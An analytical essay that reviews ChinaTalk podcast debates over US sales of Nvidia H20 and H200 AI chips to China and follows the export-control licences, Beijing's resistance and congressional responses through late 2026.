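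Trump's claim that China had a chip equivalent to the H20 was partly right. Huawei's Ascend 910C does arithmetic about five times as fast as an H20, but its memory is slower, at 3.2 terabytes per second. Huawei had been unable to buy that memory legally since December 2024.

Heim cared more about the number of chips sold than their quality. Lutnick had said Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips a year, and Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s, or five for every Ascend. Heim said selling a few thousand chips, or even 200,000, would be "a vastly different debate". If he could get one thing from the government, he would ask for fewer chips to be sold.

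The ratio depends on which estimate of Huawei's output is right. Rhodium Group traced the 200,000 to internal US government sources. Others projected 700,000 or more for 2025, counting processor dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies, which would cut the ratio to about 1.4 to one. The ratio also differs between memory bandwidth and arithmetic. If all 200,000 Ascends were 910Cs, a million H20s would have six times their total memory bandwidth but about the same total arithmetic. Heim's argument is therefore strong for inference but weak for training.

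### The arguments for selling, and the replies

Miller said both sides wanted America to lead in AI but disagreed about how to get there. Supporters of sales argued that each H20 sold in China took a customer away from Huawei, but Heim's figures suggest Huawei would sell every chip it made either way. Heim said that if he ran the Chinese government, he would guarantee the sale of all of Huawei's chips and meet the remaining demand with Nvidia's. Huang often said the controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50. Schneider replied that Nvidia had never published the figures, and that if the market had become much smaller, a 50 percent share would not mean Huawei had made up for Nvidia's lost sales.

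Heim also thought China would build its own chip industry regardless of what Nvidia sold, because China regarded this as "an existential priority". Most advanced chips are not AI chips. Phone makers are usually the first to pay for the newest manufacturing process, and factories later use what they learn from making phone chips to make AI chips.

Miller pressed Heim on whether Chinese companies would help Huawei, suggesting they might buy some Ascend chips to please officials, leave them in a closet and build their products on Nvidia. Heim thought the companies were genuinely hedging because they did not know when Washington would cut them off. Schneider partly agreed with Miller because Alibaba's chip buyers wanted the best data centre for the money, but he said they also knew that "this door could be closed at any time", to which Heim replied that "we closed it".

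Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies have a further incentive to help Huawei. If Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips whenever Huawei's improve, these companies can get better Nvidia chips by supporting Huawei.

Lutnick defended the sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology, above all to CUDA. Miller compared this dependence with reliance on the most advanced lithography machines, which take perhaps a decade to copy. Heim thought CUDA was much easier to replace. A company only has to rewrite its code once, as Google did when it moved to its own chips, and Huawei was reportedly working on software to run CUDA-based models on Ascends. He cited Volkswagen, which made a great deal of money in China but did not stop BYD from becoming a competitor. He would happily sell China AI systems that did not repeat party propaganda, but he argued that selling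 chips does not spread American values, because the owner can run anything on them.

A one-time burden can still slow companies down, and Heim believed the next three or four years might be the ones that mattered, so even a short delay to Huawei would be worth something. But he judged it a greater danger that the H20s would add to China's computing power during those same years.

The revenue argument was simpler. In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia valued the future Chinese market at nearly $50 billion a year and warned that losing it would benefit foreign competitors. Schneider contrasted Nvidia with Intel, which got 35 percent of its revenue from selling processors to China. He argued that Nvidia was worth $4 trillion and would be fine without another $10 billion. His $10 billion figure looks low, since Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in a single quarter, but he was right that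 the company would be fine. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* shows revenue up 65 percent, to $215.9 billion, in the year to January 2026.

Miller pointed out that other American companies had reason to oppose the sales, because chips that make money for Nvidia also strengthen the Chinese rivals of American AI labs and cloud providers. Anthropic objected loudly, but most of the others said nothing. Heim said people at these companies had told him they would rather not antagonize Huang, because they needed his chips. Anthropic was moving to chips from Google and Amazon, so it could object with less risk.

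### Whether chip sales make a war over Taiwan less likely

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that access to chips made in Taiwan gives Beijing a reason not to attack the island. If China cannot have TSMC's chips, it loses less by destroying the factories.

Schneider thought AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind. The leader would first consider politics in Beijing and Taipei, whether the army could be trusted to work as planned, whether America would fight, and whether Japan would let it fight from Japanese bases. Thompson accused his opponents of treating China as a prop in an American story. Schneider replied that Thompson was doing the same by assuming that an invasion was China's only way out of a chip shortage. That ignored what Chinese engineers could do under constraints, as DeepSeek's had shown. Schneider added that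 a large American lead might even prevent a war by convincing Beijing that China would lose.

Miller pointed out that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sends to China are for phones and computers. Chinese firms could still order those, so cutting off AI chips removes only a small part of whatever restraint the trade provides. He also doubted that Xi regarded AI as decisive, because SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was still using scarce advanced capacity for phone chips. Heim accepted Thompson's argument "on the margin".

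That seems about right for 2025, but Miller's evidence would be less reassuring if Beijing came to see AI as decisive. Beijing would then care much more about losing access to the chips, which would strengthen Thompson's argument. Americans who support the controls because AI may decide the balance of power have to accept that Beijing could reach the same conclusion.

### When AI matters, and what else Washington could have asked for

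Heim conceded that much of his case depended on timing. Chips improve so fast that nobody would care about H20s in five or six years. If AI was not going to be decisive by then, America could sell them, take the money and tighten the rules later. He was unsure whether it would be, but he worked on national security risks and did not think the benefits justified the risk of selling the chips.

The same rate of improvement made Heim wary of Trump's next idea, which was to sell China a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Heim said a chip cut by that much would still belong to the same generation and be two or three times as good as Huawei's. To be really worse, he said, it would have to be worse by a factor of about seven.

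He proposed renting China computing power instead. Chinese companies can legally use Nvidia chips remotely in American-run data centres, and Dong reports that ByteDance already trains models on Oracle's cloud. American firms would earn the money, perhaps more of it, and could cut off a customer with military links. Renting addresses the worry about losing control of the chips, but it does little to limit China's computing power, because a rented chip is as useful to a Chinese lab as one it owns. It also requires the cloud company to know who its customer really is. Heim himself said that knowing a chip is at Tencent doesn't reveal whether the army is using it remotely, and a front company could hide a user from an American provider too. Some members of Congress wanted to restrict this remote access with a Remote Access Security Act.

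Schneider's main complaint was that the sale contradicted the AI Action Plan. He argued that a government that says it must dominate AI, and names China as its chief rival, should not help China without getting much in return. He would have understood trading the chips for Chinese restraint towards the Philippines, or spending the 15 percent on drones for Taiwan or more export inspectors. Heim would also have sold the H20 for a real security concession, but thought 15 percent of the revenue was "just money". The administration could answer that keeping China dependent on American technology is a way to dominate, and if that is right, the sale doesn't contradict the plan.

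Both men worried more about high-bandwidth memory, which Beijing had reportedly asked Washington to release. Heim said that if he were China, he would ask for memory before H20s. An H20 is a finished product that will be out of date in a few years, while memory would help Huawei make better chips and more of them. Chinese firms had reportedly only begun trial production of HBM3, while Nvidia was moving to the next two generations. With enough foreign memory, Huawei might one day also compete with Nvidia abroad.

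### Beijing's warnings and the sales that never came

Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20. About a week after Nvidia's July announcement, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about spying through foreign chips. The internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over a suspected kill switch, and on 9 August state television reported that the chips might contain backdoors.

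Miller offered three explanations and thought all of them might be true. The security services may have been genuinely afraid, since Congress was debating a Chip Security Act that would make advanced chips report their location. Officials may have wanted companies to buy from Huawei. Or Beijing may have been pressuring Nvidia to lobby Washington for more concessions, perhaps on memory. Heim thought the first fear was based on a misunderstanding, because the bill was meant to catch chips smuggled out of places like Malaysia and Singapore. The second explanation fits with a 2024 energy-efficiency standard that set a minimum of half a teraflop (half a trillion operations a second) per watt. The H20 delivers 0.37, so the standard technically barred it, but companies had ignored the rule.

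Schneider warned against looking for a master plan, since Chinese ministries disagree with one another much as American ones do. He also warned against taking the complaints at face value, because Beijing made it easier for Washington to sell the chips by appearing not to want them. "The demand is not going anywhere," he said, and he did not expect the warnings to deter Alibaba.

By late August Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences. It thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the following quarter, but it sold about $50 million. According to TrendForce, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said large orders never materialised because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition. Total H20 revenue under the August licences came to about $60 million. At the $10,000 to $15,000 a chip implied by the projections in the episode, that is 4,000 to 6,000 chips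 instead of a million. The government's 15 percent would be about $9 million.

Chinese companies probably still wanted the H20, since they had bought $4.6 billion of them in the weeks before the ban. According to The Daily Upside, Beijing later refused to approve sales of the stronger H200 in order to help domestic chipmakers, which suggests that the state was the obstacle with the H20 too. Schneider and Heim probably judged the companies correctly and underestimated the government. Miller came closer when he said that Nvidia might win approval in Washington but not in Beijing. Rhodium Group had also questioned the assumption that Beijing would not interfere, though it too expected Nvidia to find buyers easily at first.

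This counts more against Lutnick's argument than against Heim's, because Chinese developers cannot become addicted to chips that their government discourages them from buying. Heim's fear of a million extra chips did not come true either, but that was because of Beijing's actions. In November 2026 Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

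## The H200 decision of December 2025 and what followed

By late 2025 Nvidia had sold China hardly any H20s under its new licences. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), Trump announced on Truth Social on 8 December that Nvidia could ship the H200, a much better chip, to "approved customers" in China, that the US government would take 25 percent, and that Xi had responded favourably. Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, stayed off limits. That same morning, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced an operation that intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

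The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, it performs about 989 trillion operations a second, 6.7 times the H20's 148 trillion. Its memory is 20 percent faster than the H20's, at 4.8 terabytes per second, and holds 141 gigabytes instead of 96. The H20 was good at inference but poor at training, while the H200 is good at both. Lennart Heim had said in August that a chip would need to be about seven times worse to be really worse. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does the same arithmetic only a little over twice as fast as the H200.

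Trump reportedly considered the security risk low because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) attributed this to one person familiar with the deliberations, who said officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market and overwhelming Huawei. The comparison has some basis for individual chips, but it leaves out how many Huawei can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C can do about four fifths as much arithmetic per second as the H200, and its memory is two thirds as fast. But a Chinese lab that cannot get enough Ascends still gains a great deal from H200s.

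### Alperovitch's case against the sale

Schneider responded with another emergency episode. His guest was Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and now runs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster".

Alperovitch worried most about the chips being inside China. Chinese companies could already train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore, but Chinese intelligence agencies can't put classified data on a foreign cloud. Once the chips are in private data centres inside China, the state can take them for military and intelligence networks. Schneider thought training abroad was only "10%-annoying" for a Chinese lab, so the best reason to want the chips at home was to do work too sensitive to give to a foreign company.

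Alperovitch's argument differs from Heim's about the H20, which was mostly about volume. Heim could have accepted a few thousand chips, but a classified network might need only that many. Alperovitch's argument therefore calls for a complete ban, and a ban is least effective against a small buyer with government backing. According to Schneider, Jensen Huang answered that China's military would get the chips anyway and was too sophisticated to rely on American technology for sensitive work. The Texas case gives some support to the first claim. Schneider thought it ludicrous to suppose that AI would transform every field except the military.

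Alperovitch compared the sale to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. He said nobody had even considered doing that, but the American company Control Data applied to sell Moscow a Cyber 76, one of the fastest computers of its day, for weather forecasting. The Carter administration refused in 1977 after a debate, and its refusal supports Alperovitch's policy.

He was also wrong to say that DeepSeek had built its model on H100s that were unrestricted "until recently". The October 2022 rule covered the H100 from the start, and DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists the hardware as 2,048 H800s. If DeepSeek also had H100s, it probably smuggled them in or used them in a data centre abroad. The example still shows that a Chinese lab can do a lot with good Nvidia chips, but the chips were H800s, sold through a gap in the export rules that Washington closed in 2023.

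Schneider cited a chart from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to show how much the United States stood to lose. He said it showed America and its allies with about thirteen times as much compute as China. He presented this as the current ratio but did not say how the chart counts different kinds of chips. Such a total includes the chips that serve chatbots, so it does not measure the gap between the largest training runs.

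The thirteen-to-one ratio is sensitive to sales because supply is short. If every chip sold to China would otherwise have gone to an American or allied buyer, moving one of the thirteen units leaves twelve against two, or six to one. Schneider thought it was unclear who would lead in five to fifteen years if sales were large. Alperovitch said China would, because Beijing would subsidise computing and Washington would not. He gave no figures, and at thirteen to one China would have to obtain nearly half of the other side's chips to draw level.

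Alperovitch also feared that the decision would set a precedent for loosening other controls. Washington bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but the H200 contains it, as the H20 did. He had heard that some officials also wanted to relax the controls on chipmaking equipment, which would help Huawei make more Ascend chips. He expected sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, to follow those of the H200. But ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the United States still banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, and that senators were considering a bill to make the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

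### How easily a lab can change chips

Alperovitch argued that China would not become dependent on Nvidia, and he had better evidence than Heim had offered in August. The two leading models at the time, Claude and Gemini, had reportedly been trained on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and Microsoft and Meta were designing their own chips. "There is no addiction — chips aren't cocaine," he said. American companies had switched in months, and he expected Chinese companies to move to Huawei "in days or weeks" because AI can now rewrite code from one programming interface to another.

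The examples show that a frontier lab can do without CUDA, but not that it can switch quickly. Google had been designing TPUs and their software for about a decade, and Amazon, which supplied Anthropic, was one of its major investors. A Chinese lab would be moving to chips with less mature software, from a supplier that cannot make enough of them.

The behavior of Chinese buyers in 2026 also suggests that switching is harder than Alperovitch said, at least for training. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities, particularly with Nvidia's software. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies to use domestic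 chips for inference but said they could buy some H200s for training. Buyers would not pay triple for a three-year-old design if they could move to Ascends in a few weeks. Scarcity explains part of the price, though, since a company short of every kind of chip will pay a lot for any of them.

Schneider still thought, as he had in August, that companies such as Alibaba would not rely on chips that Washington might cut off again. Alperovitch compared the sale to selling China Fords in the hope that drivers would never want another car. Schneider replied, "It's not even selling the Ford car, it's selling the axles." He also objected to calling this a sale of the American AI "stack", which to him would mean American models on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud.

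### The GAIN AI Act

Alperovitch said US government agencies had told him they could not get enough chips to run their models, and now part of the supply would go to China. The GAIN AI Act was meant to prevent this by making chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. Its sponsors included the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. The bill would have given Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business priority for Nvidia's chips, and by December both were backing it after months of silence.

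Alperovitch presented the act as mild because it only put American buyers first and did not cut China off. But he also said that American demand already exceeded supply. If he was right, American buyers would take nearly all the chips and the act would come close to a ban, which would give Nvidia good reason to fight it.

The Senate put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final text, agreed in December, left it out. Alperovitch credited Huang with killing it, but said later in the episode that it "isn't dead yet".

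In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and began to judge each application separately. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), an applicant had to show that the sale would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. The rule revived part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, but it leaves officials to decide whether American buyers are losing out, whereas the act would have let those buyers claim the chips themselves.

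The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* also reported that sales to China would be capped at half the number of chips sold in the United States. That ratio would be far better for China than one to thirteen. The cap is much tighter if it counts only H200s, because American buyers had largely moved on to Blackwell.

The testing requirement may also have eased the legal doubts about the 15 percent share of H20 sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must be imported into America for testing. The government charges its 25 percent as an import tariff, which looks much less like a fee for an export licence.

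### Readers' objections and the missing guest

Some of the strongest objections to the episode came from ChinaTalk's readers. One called it "obscenely irresponsible" to make harming China's economy a goal of American policy, and quoted the episode's claim that stronger Chinese competitors would harm American industry for decades. The reader asked why the United States should sell chips to Japan or Europe if competition is so harmful. Another reader thought that China would be getting chips at least one generation old, that its army would have plenty of compute anyway, and that a prosperous China was better for the world than a declining one.

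ChinaTalk's reply, apparently by Schneider, was that Japan and Europe are treaty allies and China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. The writer added that he was less keen than Alperovitch on slowing China's growth. Alperovitch had said he would rather "kneecap Chinese competitors", but the line the reader quoted was Schneider's. The reply about allies is sound on military power, where one side's gain can be the other's loss. It doesn't address the point about trade, and the security case against the H200 can be made without the claim about American industry.

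A third reader wrote that if the H200 was enough to make America lose the race, America deserved to lose. The reply was, "But why take the chance?" That is reasonable if the sales bring America little, but the two sides disagree about whether they do. Supporters of the sales, such as the technology consultant Paul Triolo, have long argued that the controls themselves do harm by pushing China to build its own chip industry sooner. Alperovitch answered that Xi would demand a domestic chip industry with or without the controls.

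No guest on either emergency episode favoured the sales. In August Chris Miller pressed Heim with the supporters' arguments, but in December Schneider and Alperovitch agreed on nearly everything, and neither challenged the errors about DeepSeek and the Soviet Union. Schneider did invite Huang, Nvidia and the White House to argue their side on the show. When a reader suggested Ben Thompson as a guest, ChinaTalk replied that Thompson had "an open invitation" and was not totally off base, though it called his argument about Taiwan "truly wild".

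### From licences to deliveries in 2026

Near the end of the episode, Schneider joked that the Ministry of State Security might save the day by deciding that the chips were a CIA plot, which he called a long shot. Beijing then blocked most of the sales, though the reported reason was dependence on American technology.

On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had arrived. In July Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that shipments had begun but were "very few". American paperwork was probably not the main obstacle by then. Three people told The Information that Kessler had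 pressed staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in November. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 300,000 as AMD chips, which leaves about 579,000 from Nvidia. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, although the Pentagon designates Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. If all the Nvidia chips were H200s, they could do as much arithmetic as 3.9 million H20s, nearly four times the shipment that had alarmed Heim. The records, dated 11 May,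 mark every approved sale "Approved, not shipped".

The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and AsiaOne reported that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

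These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, well below the price of even an H20. Nvidia must have booked most of the Hong Kong stock in another quarter or not yet counted it as sold, unless the estimate, which came from two unnamed people, is too high.

The delay accidentally tested Alperovitch's forecast that Chinese labs, which he said lacked only compute, would quickly catch up once they had H200s. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier, in the same month that Kessler counted "very few" deliveries, so the H200 sales cannot explain K3. Chinese labs were narrowing the gap with smuggled and rented chips, older stock, domestic chips and better methods, and more compute might have taken them further. By Schneider's count that July, the overall balance of compute had hardly changed.

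Congress meanwhile tried to gain a say over the licences. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would require notice to Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 was sold to an adversary, much as the law does for arms sales. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 a month later, according to Roll Call (2026). Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the approved text added a ban on Blackwell sales for at least two years. In November the Senate was still considering proposals for Congress to review such sales.

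The administration itself changed direction that month, but on chips that Chinese companies rent. Huang had just resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November BIS issued a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) unusually described as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.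 An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of Biden's AI Diffusion rule.

Alperovitch had wanted a crackdown on data centres in Malaysia. Heim had preferred renting to selling, but the new rule makes large rentals harder while licences to sell H200s remain available. If Beijing makes Chinese companies keep most of their H200s abroad, a foreign data centre that serves them may now need Washington's permission as well. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
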